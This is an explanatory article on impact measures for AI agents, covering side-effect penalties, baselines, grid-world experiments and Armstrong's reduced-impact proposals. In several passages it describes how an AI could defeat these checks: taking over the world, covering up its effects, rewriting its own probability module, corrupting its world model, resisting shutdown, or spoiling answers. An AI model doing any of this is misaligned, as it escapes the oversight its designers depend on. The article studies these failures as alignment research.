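# Impact measures: penalising AI agents for large effects on the world

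## Why penalise impact, and what a penalty consists of

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what the agent can still achieve in it. AI safety researchers multiply this score by a weight to get an impact penalty, which they subtract from the reward the agent earns for its task. They want the agent to do its job and otherwise leave the world much as it was. The idea comes from work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its designers define.

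Suppose designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot will probably knock the vase over. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so even a tiny gain in speed is enough to favour the straight path. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for.

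Some tasks require destruction, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase example with one in which an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the first agent could reach its goal without breaking the vase by taking a little longer, while the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good penalty should stop the first agent from breaking the vase and still let the second make the omelette.

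Language-model agents that now handle people's email and files cause side effects like the one in the vase example. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models from early 2026 on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and checked every change the agents made against a list of what the user had authorised. The agents made an unauthorised change in 12.8 per cent of the runs that reached the goal. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. Without those requests the rate is 4.1 per cent, which is the better estimate for failures like the vase. Sometimes the wording of a request prompts the damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes agents that deleted originals or overwrote source files after users asked them to "clean up" or to keep only the final version. The theory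 below fits these agents only loosely, because they do not solve for the best policy under an explicit reward.

### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase protects the vase but nothing else. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer who patches the reward after each accident protects only against kinds of accident that have already happened.

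Logicians met a similar difficulty in the 1960s and named it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. A machine cannot deduce from these rules alone that a red object is still red after being moved into the garden. It needs a further axiom for each property that each action leaves unchanged. M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians avoided this with a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

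*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem of side effects to the frame problem in logic. A logician has to specify everything an action does not change, and a reward designer has to specify everything it should not change. Logicians can use a law of inertia, which assumes that things stay the same unless an action changes them. An impact penalty gives the designer a similar default by treating a change as unwanted unless the task reward for it outweighs the penalty.

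That default needs more defence than the logician's, because it concerns what people want and not only what happens. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the usual argument that people have been acting in the room for a long time, so its present state already reflects their preferences, and a careless change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Their experiments also show where the default fails. In one small simulated room, a toy train stops running unless the robot puts in a fresh battery. The owner wants the train to run, but the task reward does not include this. Two penalties on change both counted using up the battery as damage, so the train ran down.

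Could designers write the full list if they tried hard enough? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put a lower bound on the effort. In their model the designer has true preferences r\* over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy reward r̂, and a very capable agent picks whatever policy scores best on the proxy. If the true value of the result is to stay above a safety threshold, the information that the proxy carries about the true preferences must satisfy

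I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a statistical distance between the safety threshold and roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. Any one exact future is very hard to bring about, so p is tiny and the bound is enormous. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which could take terabytes to describe. Designers can patch any single failure once they have seen it, but there are too many to patch in advance.

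The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, although a second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and reaches a bound of the same form. It also requires that the proxy reward contain no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences contain. A penalty that the agent computes from its own model of the environment does not meet this condition, so the theorem neither rules out such penalties nor shows that they work.

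Impact measures rest on the hope that "change little" is easier to specify than everything people value. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, called this "minimalistic value alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Her extreme case is a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because its designers asked for paperclips. The loss of the Earth is also a side effect, so a general penalty might prevent it even if the designers never thought of it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, use a puzzle of Eliezer Yudkowsky's in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate "and do nothing else", which is the part of the task that low-impact research addresses.

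### States, actions and Q-values

Most work on impact penalties uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. One of the actions is usually a no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

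Suppose a robot starts at one end of a room and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the other end and 0 at every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route takes four steps, and the first step breaks a vase. The route around the vase takes six steps. Each state records where the robot is and whether the vase is intact.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

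Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the best Q-value in the next state)

The direct route, which smashes the vase, earns the reward on the fourth action, after three steps of discounting, so its first step has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Going round the vase gives 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A no-op followed by the direct route gives 0.9⁴ = 0.656, which is still higher than going round under this reward.

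Now subtract 0.3 at the moment the vase breaks:

| First action | Q-value, task reward only | Q-value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 0.729 | 0.429 |
| No-op | 0.656 | 0.531 |
| Start on the way round | 0.590 | 0.590 |

The ranking reverses, so the robot takes the detour. The value of the no-op also falls, because the best option after waiting is now the longer route.

### The general form and its three open choices

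Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the reward with a penalty in a form that covers most proposals:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified, sₜ the state at time t, bₜ the baseline state for comparison, d the measure of deviation between the two, and λ the penalty weight. Researchers think of the true reward as having two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its surroundings. Designers usually get the first part roughly right, since it is what they built the agent for. The penalty is a coarse stand-in for the second. It addresses only side effects that come from faults in the reward, which would remain even if the agent found a perfect policy for the reward it has. A robot that breaks a vase because it is still learning to steer has a different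 problem, which researchers study as safe exploration.

The baseline is the first thing the formula doesn't specify. It could be the agent's starting state, the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, or the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at this step only. A no-op makes "doing nothing" precise in a toy room, but the phrase is vague in other settings, as Krakovna conceded on AXRP. For example, a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive.

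The deviation measure has to reflect how large a change is. Testing only whether the agent can still get back to the starting state doesn't achieve this. If the task requires breaking an egg, the agent can't get back to that state afterwards, so also setting the kitchen on fire adds no penalty. Naiff and Goel add that the agent needs a good model of the world to compute any deviation, and that only predictable effects can sensibly count, because almost everything the agent does will eventually alter the weather.

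The last choice is the weight λ, which must be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase but low enough to let a cook crack eggs. In the example above, the detour lowers the robot's return by 0.729 − 0.590, or about 0.14. If breaking the vase scores a deviation of 1, the robot takes the detour for any λ above 0.14. Now suppose a cook earns a reward of 1 for an omelette on its fourth step, and cracking the eggs on the first step also scores a deviation of 1 in total. The omelette is then worth making as long as λ stays below 0.729. Any weight between 0.14 and 0.729 therefore gives the right behaviour in both cases.

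This is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large the reward. But the penalty doesn't measure necessity either. It is weighed against reward, so it separates needless effects from necessary ones only to the extent that the agent can avoid the needless ones with little loss of reward. If the way round the vase takes 30 steps instead of six, λ has to exceed 0.68 to save the vase, and almost no safe weights remain.

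### Reward design as a repeated game

So far the penalty has been justified as a substitute for preferences the designer forgot to specify. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) justify it in a way that does not require the first reward function to be any good. They describe reward design as an iterated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent works out and follows the best policy for it, the designers see what goes wrong and correct the reward function, and the agent optimises the new one. Performance is judged by the total reward over all rounds, measured by the reward function the designers should have written in the first place.

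Mistakes differ in whether their effects last beyond the current round. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place loses one round. If it breaks expensive equipment, the equipment stays broken even if the designers fix the reward the same afternoon. In the room with the vase, the robot gained 0.14 in the first round by smashing the vase. If the corrected reward is for flowers in that vase, the robot has lost all the reward it could have earned under the new rule, in this round and all later ones.

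The agent cannot know which reward the designers will eventually settle on, so Turner and colleagues propose attainable utility preservation, in which the agent protects its ability to pursue many different rewards. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and damage to a machine interferes with every goal that needs the widgets it could have made. If the same damage hinders most goals, then protecting the ability to pursue an arbitrary handful of them will tend to protect the ability to pursue the correct one. The method depends on this assumption, so it does not protect a correct goal that relies on something no other goal involves. Turner and colleagues also use the game to interpret λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be.

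Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2020 paper by supposing that the agent will face a second, unknown task in the same room, with no reset in between. Theoretical work on incomplete rewards also points to this conclusion. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied rewards that cover only some of the attributes a person cares about. They gave conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low, and showed that letting the person update the reward over time can lead to better results.

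The game assumes that the designers notice the mistake and can still correct it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of user reports about AI agents that damaged files, gives some idea of how often people fail to notice mistakes at first. Among reports that showed when the user noticed the harm, 83 per cent described noticing at once and 10 per cent only later. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since nobody reports damage they never find. Some of the harm, such as a leaked password or key, could not be undone once it was noticed.

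### History

Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in a 2012 blog post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. He imagined an AI with a bounded goal, such as making up to a thousand paperclips, and a penalty for differences between the world with the AI and the world without it. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty over the whole world would lead to a machine that exerts a great deal of power to keep everything on course. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015, looked for a general definition of low impact. Between those dates, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical research problems for machine learning and suggested an "impact regularizer", either defined by hand or learned across many tasks. In 2018, Krakovna's group at DeepMind separated the baseline from the deviation measure and tested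 combinations of them in small simulated worlds. Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation in 2019, and the future-task method came in 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still starts from Turner's version, which subtracts a weighted penalty from a task reward that the designer may have got wrong.

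## Comparing the world with the AI and the world without it

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition of low impact that would hold even for an AI powerful enough to cover the Earth in factories. They therefore could not assume a small room with a known list of states. Their definition compares two predictions of the future, one in which the AI runs and one in which it never successfully switches on. Later work in reinforcement learning mostly replaces the second with a future in which the agent takes no-ops. The AI maximises

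U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is the penalty and μ is the weight that other papers call λ. The designers put a ceiling on u, such as Armstrong's thousand paperclips, that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Without a ceiling, the AI could accept any penalty in exchange for enough extra paperclips.

### A switch that might fail

The comparison requires a precise definition of "without the AI". Armstrong and Levinstein provide one by making the AI's activation depend on chance. A signal to turn the AI on travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through and turns the AI on, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI can then compare the probability of any future given X with its probability given ¬X. Both are well defined even if X is almost certain, because a conditional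 probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

If the signal failed, people would probably try again. The world "without the AI" would then contain the same AI a little later, so even a drastic plan would seem to change nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other methods to make the AI disregard such attempts. They also put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is running, so that news of its existence does not itself change the world, but they rely on the penalty to restrain it.

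### Coarse graining

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI ran. Every such world therefore has a probability of zero either given X or given ¬X, and a direct comparison finds a total difference whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by coarse graining, which means sorting worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in a cell as the same. They choose a very large number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds share a cell if all these variables have the same values. Writing V_w for the values in world w, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

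R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

A simple example uses three yes-or-no variables: whether the Shanghai market closes up on a certain day, whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average, and whether the South Pole is brighter than usual. Their possible combinations form 2³ = 8 cells. If each variable is an independent, fair coin flip without the AI, each cell has a probability of 0.125. The table compares three plans.

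| Plan | Cell probabilities given X | Largest difference | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a few paperclips, which nudges the chance that the market rises to 0.51 | 0.1275 in four cells, 0.1225 in four | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Rig the market so that it certainly rises | 0.25 in four cells, 0 in four | 0.125 | 1 |
| Take over the world and force one outcome with probability 0.9 | 0.9 in one cell, about 0.014 in each of the others | 0.775 | 1.55 |

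If u is 0.9 for the modest plan and 1 for the takeover, and μ is 1, the modest plan scores 0.8975 and the takeover scores 0.225. The takeover scores higher only if μ is below about 0.13.

The second row shows a weakness of using the maximum. With 30 such variables instead of three, there are about a billion cells, and rigging the market changes each by only about a billionth. The largest difference is therefore almost zero, although the market is just as rigged. The sum of the differences stays at 1 however many variables the designers add. Armstrong's 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, used a sum of this kind, and the later paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum.

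The AI only estimates how its plans would shift the billions of variables, so nobody has to measure them. The variables can also be defined roughly. For example, the closing numbers of the stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists and the wire carries noise. But designers have to leave out variables that directly reveal X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption.

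A sufficiently powerful AI could still take over and then set every variable to its expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to stop it before then, because it would have to gain that power without disturbing the variables along the way. Each added variable makes that harder, though they do not prove that any number of variables would prevent a takeover.

### Why the AI compares predictions

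Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides the election in her favour. Armstrong and Levinstein still want to count the breakfast as low impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the election. The AI could not predict which candidate the apricots would help, so its probability that Alice would win was the same given X and given ¬X, and the breakfast adds nothing to R.

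The AI must estimate an event's probability in each world and then subtract one from the other. Armstrong's 2012 post explains this with a hurricane. Suppose one strikes Florida with probability 0.1 whether or not the AI runs, but the AI's activity stirs the air enough to make the weather in the two worlds independent. Subtracting the probabilities gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The chance that a hurricane strikes in exactly one of the two worlds is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a penalty based on that number would penalise any action that moves air. Subtracting the probabilities would still penalise an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into Florida, because the probability with the AI running rises to nearly 1.

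Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on difficulties with the idea, objects that this confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it. The AI might be free to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Coarse graining partly answers the objection. Even if the AI cannot predict who would die, it can predict how many would, so a variable that counts deaths would register the poison. But harm that the AI cannot foresee even in total would still go unpenalised.

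### Three other measures of impact

A person who sits down to play chess against the computer Deep Blue cannot predict the moves but can predict the result, because they know what the machine is built to do. Armstrong argued in 2012 that the goal of an unrestrained superintelligent AI would likewise be the most important fact about the future. If an AI has low impact, by contrast, learning that it ran should hardly change anyone's expectations. The 2015 paper turns this into a penalty:

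R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E is an expected value, 𝒰 is a large set of utility functions, and ℱ is a large set of facts about the world. The facts reveal effects that cancel out on average. For example, if wet and dry summers are equally likely, an AI that adds ten million tonnes to the wheat harvest in a wet summer and destroys ten million in a dry one leaves the expected harvest unchanged. But a gap of ten million tonnes appears once S includes the fact that the summer is dry. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself could pick functions for 𝒰 that are likely to include everything people care about. Attainable utility preservation also uses a set of goals, but it measures how well the agent could achieve them, whereas this penalty measures how well the world is expected to score on them.

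The next measure treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later detect that it had run. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed little. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power, that examines a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on. With all the data it might always find some trace of the AI, so they ask how much it needs:

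R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10, or the same with the ratio inverted

Here g^ρ is a random sample of a proportion ρ of the data in the slice, and b is what was known before X. E′ is the real AI's estimate, since it can only guess what the ideal reasoner would conclude. The reasoner needs only a tiny sample to detect the AI's effect if the AI has paved over the continents, but may need nearly all the data if it has made one paperclip. This R therefore grows as impact shrinks, so designers would have to reverse it, for instance by using 1 − ρ, before subtracting it as a penalty.

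When Armstrong first proposed the test in a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*, a reader objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would also have to recreate the people, their memories and the art they would have made, and overtake light that had already left the solar system. The cover-up would have to fool a reasoner more capable than the AI. He also proposed examining a longer period of time and using more precise data from far from Earth, where traces are harder to erase. These obstacles make a complete cover-up very unlikely, but they do not stop an AI from doing harm that fades within 50 years.

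The last approach compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions, such as their averages, spread and peaks, and ignores individual worlds. A powerful AI that optimises the future should make the distribution much more concentrated than it would otherwise be. But an AI might produce a distribution of the right shape in which every likely world is full of paperclips.

The standard measure of the difference between distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

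D(P_¬X ‖ P_X) = Σ P_¬X(w) · log[P_¬X(w) / P_X(w)]

The divergence fails here because it is infinite even if the AI does nothing. Any world in which the gas blocked the signal has a positive probability under P_¬X and zero probability under P_X, and the formula divides by that zero. Coarse graining removes this infinity because the cells do not record X, but the divergence becomes infinite again if a plan rules out even one possible cell, as rigging the market does in the table. Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded alternatives, known as Bregman divergences, but do not show that any of them works.

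### When every action has the maximum impact

If low impact is defined simply as affecting as few things as possible, penalising impact does not change the AI's behaviour, because every action affects everything within its reach. Arbital gives the example of moving a thumb, which sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually disturb atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore receives the same penalty, and subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged.

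This failure could stay hidden during training. An AI with a crude model of the world may see only a few effects of each action and learn to limit them. Once it learns enough physics to see that everything is connected, the penalty stops working, just as the AI becomes powerful. Measuring how far particles move, instead of how many move, does not solve the problem. The AI will rearrange the whole atmosphere whatever it does, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid rearranging it to suit its goal.

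The simplest version of this objection does not apply to Armstrong's measures, because moving a thumb does not change anyone's forecast for the Shanghai market. They are still vulnerable to it if the AI becomes much better at forecasting. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, another of his 2013 posts, describes a design that should fail safely in that case. A "master" AI can only write a program for a "disciple" AI, and a random process decides whether the disciple receives it. An empty program leads to the same future whether or not the disciple receives it, so its penalty is exactly zero. If the master can trace more consequences than its designers expected, every other program gets a larger penalty, and the master tends to write the empty one.

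Yudkowsky's objection, that the AI would seize power to keep the world on its expected course, also depends on whether inaction is penalised. Another commenter on the 2012 post replied that if u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has zero penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. The measure then only has to give a takeover a penalty above 1 and leave some useful action worth doing. The counter-argument was that no option would have zero penalty, because physics is so unstable that even switching a transistor eventually changes the weather.

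The commenter had the better argument about chaotic effects. Turning over one coin among a million changes whether the total number of heads is odd, but it does not change the probability of an odd total for someone who has not seen the other coins. The AI's effect on the weather is similar, as long as the AI cannot predict the other influences on the weather. The argument does not apply to consequences that the AI can foresee. If its answer to a mathematical question will predictably lead to a new source of energy, the penalty gives it a reason to withhold or spoil the answer.

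### Choosing what to count

Even with perfect forecasts, someone must still decide which changes count as large. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that discovers it has tipped the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace far less mass. People care far more about the killing, but no physical measure implies this. Arbital calls the choice of variables "value-laden", which casts doubt on the hope that low impact is simpler to specify than human values.

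Armstrong and Levinstein need so many variables, of such different kinds, that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them, even if each variable is unimportant in itself. This is a reasonable answer for a takeover, but a weak one for smaller harms. An AI that killed one person to save time would not affect the rotation of Io, and probably not the Shanghai market. To prevent a killing like this, or a broken vase, designers have to include variables that people care about.

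Useful work also has to change something, and an AI penalised for changing the world may try to cancel the effects of its work. Arbital gives the examples of an AI that cures cancer and then kills other people to keep the death rate steady, and one that paints cars pink and obscures people's vision so that they don't notice. Designers could exempt the consequences of a completed task, but the exemption would also cover pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Telling acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones again requires values. Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting a specific output, such as a message. Arbital suggests the more modest use of ranking a plan's effects by size so that human operators can review the largest.

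### A penalty the AI calculates itself

Armstrong and Levinstein were also worried about self-modification. A utility function assigns a value to each possible world, but R depends on the AI's beliefs, because the AI's own probability module estimates the future given X and given ¬X. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* pointed out that an AI could rewrite this module to return zero for every probability, which would make R zero, and then optimise the universe.

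An AI that wants low impact should foresee this result and refuse to make the change. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by this argument, because it depends on how R refers to the module. If R uses the output of a particular box, the AI can tamper with the box. Armstrong's 2013 post proposes writing the module's code into the definition of R, so changing the physical copy would make no difference. But the AI might still alter the data before they reach the module.

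Another problem with a fixed module is that the rest of the AI may learn to foresee harms that the module cannot, and R would not include them. If the module improves along with the AI, its measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by the word. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem when they reviewed the field in 2023. They think an AI has even more reason to corrupt its world model than its reward signal, because a false belief that its impact is low would leave it free to pursue its goals in the real world.

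## Choosing the baseline the agent is compared with

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world without the AI. Researchers have also tested the agent's starting state and the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the current step only. The choice matters because the penalty gives the agent a reason to move the world towards the baseline, sometimes by doing things nobody wants.

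### The starting state

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent compares the current state with s₀, the state of the world when its designers deployed it. This requires no simulation. Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the designers' true goals. The starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that the world already suited those goals when the agent arrived.

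But the world also changes without the agent, as when clock hands move or people eat lunch. An agent compared with the starting state is penalised for those changes too, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and demonstrate it in a grid world set in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it. This is a loss compared with the start, and the agent avoids the penalty for it by pushing the dish off the belt.

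Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a formal test for interference. They remove the task reward, so that the agent earns only the part of its reward that concerns side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing. In their simplest example, which has two states, the world moves permanently from x₀ to x₁ by default, but the agent can hold it at x₀. If the agent is rewarded for being able to reach whichever state a future task requires, it earns more by blocking the change unless x₁ is much more likely to be the required state. With a discount factor of 0.9, x₁ has to be at least ten times as likely as x₀.

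### Inaction since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken only no-ops. To find it, the agent simulates the world from s₀ to the present step. The human eats the sushi in the simulation too, so the agent no longer has a reason to take it. Using this baseline now means assuming that the world would have developed well if left alone.

This fails when the agent's task is to prevent something bad. In another of the grid worlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In the simulated copy nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks, and from then on the intact vase counts as a deviation.

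Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 per step for this deviation and 15 steps remain. If it leaves the vase in safety, the total penalty is 7.5. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, the total is only 1.5, and the agent has already collected its reward for the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

### Stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. The comparison starts from the previous state instead of s₀, and the baseline is what would have followed if the agent had taken a no-op in place of its last action. They assume that people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent has done, so each new state becomes the starting point for the next comparison.

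The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase once, at the step when it earns the reward. Afterwards, standing still matches the baseline and adds no penalty, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, the breakage is part of the baseline, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing after dropping it. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent takes only no-ops from a given state onwards. The agent compares a rollout from the state its action produced with one from the state a no-op would have produced.

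For example, suppose an agent picks up a vase from a table and puts it on the conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later:

| Steps after the action | Rollout after putting the vase on the belt | Rollout after a no-op |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the table |
| 1 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the table |
| 2 and later | Broken | Intact, on the table |

Let V be 1 in any state with an intact vase and 0 otherwise. A comparison at step 0 alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the action looks harmless. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the values along each rollout, with less weight on later steps:

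rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

With γ = 0.9, the rollout on the belt is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 and the rollout on the table is worth 1. The agent receives a penalty equal to the difference, 0.81, when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the rollouts only at time step 9. This is easier to compute but misses anything that breaks later.

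### The sushi and vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It explored less and less over the first 9,000 and took no random actions in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

The team combined each baseline with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Unreachability is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability is how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. For every combination, they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best score on a performance measure hidden from the agent, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired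 behaviour.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removes the sushi with relative reachability and attainable utility, but not with unreachability | Vase stays safe |
| Inaction since the start | Human eats the sushi | Agent puts the vase back with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | Human eats the sushi | Vase stays safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt. The failing combinations mostly scored 0, so a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty.

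The exceptions are due to the deviation measures, so they don't count in favour of the two older baselines. Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can never return to the starting state there, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. On the vase belt, some measures avoid offsetting because they penalise only permanent losses, and an agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the baseline's properties. It adds that separate experiments on attainable utility preservation gave similar results, except in one test with an off switch.

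Krakovna and colleagues gave every method favourable conditions. They tuned the weight using a score that a real designer would not have, and supplied a perfect model of what a no-op would do. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes. The grid worlds are also very sensitive tests, because the agent loses no task reward by misbehaving in either of them, so even a tiny penalty can decide what it does. The experiments show which baselines create a bad incentive, but not how often that incentive would outweigh the reward for a real task.

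Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the original reasons: the agent is penalised only once for each action and never for a no-op. However, the paper's method penalises only negative effects.

### The open door

Rollouts do not give the agent a reason to prevent every delayed effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close the door.

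Inaction since the start handles this case correctly. In that baseline the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so closing the door brings the world closer to the baseline. But closing the door is also a form of offsetting. People want the agent to undo the open door, which was only a means of getting out, but not the rescue of the vase, which was the purpose of the task. Inaction since the start creates an incentive to undo both, which stepwise inaction removes.

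Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, and changing the task reward. Designers would reward the agent at every step while the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back in danger than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being shut down.

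In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), offers an alternative for tasks with occasional rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline at once, while the open door still counts against the agent until the agent reaches the store. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent would plan several steps together and compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same short period. It could close a door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may now rely on.

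Lindner and colleagues would prefer to separate the two kinds of offsetting directly. Given a causal graph of the environment, the agent could avoid undoing the effects of reaching its goal while remaining free to undo other effects. This works only for tasks with a definite goal, and someone has to supply the graph.

### When the outcome depends on chance

Each baseline described so far is a single state. In a chaotic world, comparing single states would penalise almost every action, as in Armstrong's hurricane example. To avoid this, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced more complex test worlds, samples many possible outcomes with and without the agent's actions and compares the two distributions. Lindner and colleagues also favour comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did.

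Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that comparisons with the baseline should hold chance events fixed. Suppose a person who walks into a room has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock it over, and should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent of cases. An agent that always stopped the person but broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the overall probability unchanged, so comparing probabilities would not detect what it had done. With chance events held fixed, the person knocks over the vase either in both versions being compared or in neither. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it outside simulation.

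### When doing nothing causes a crash

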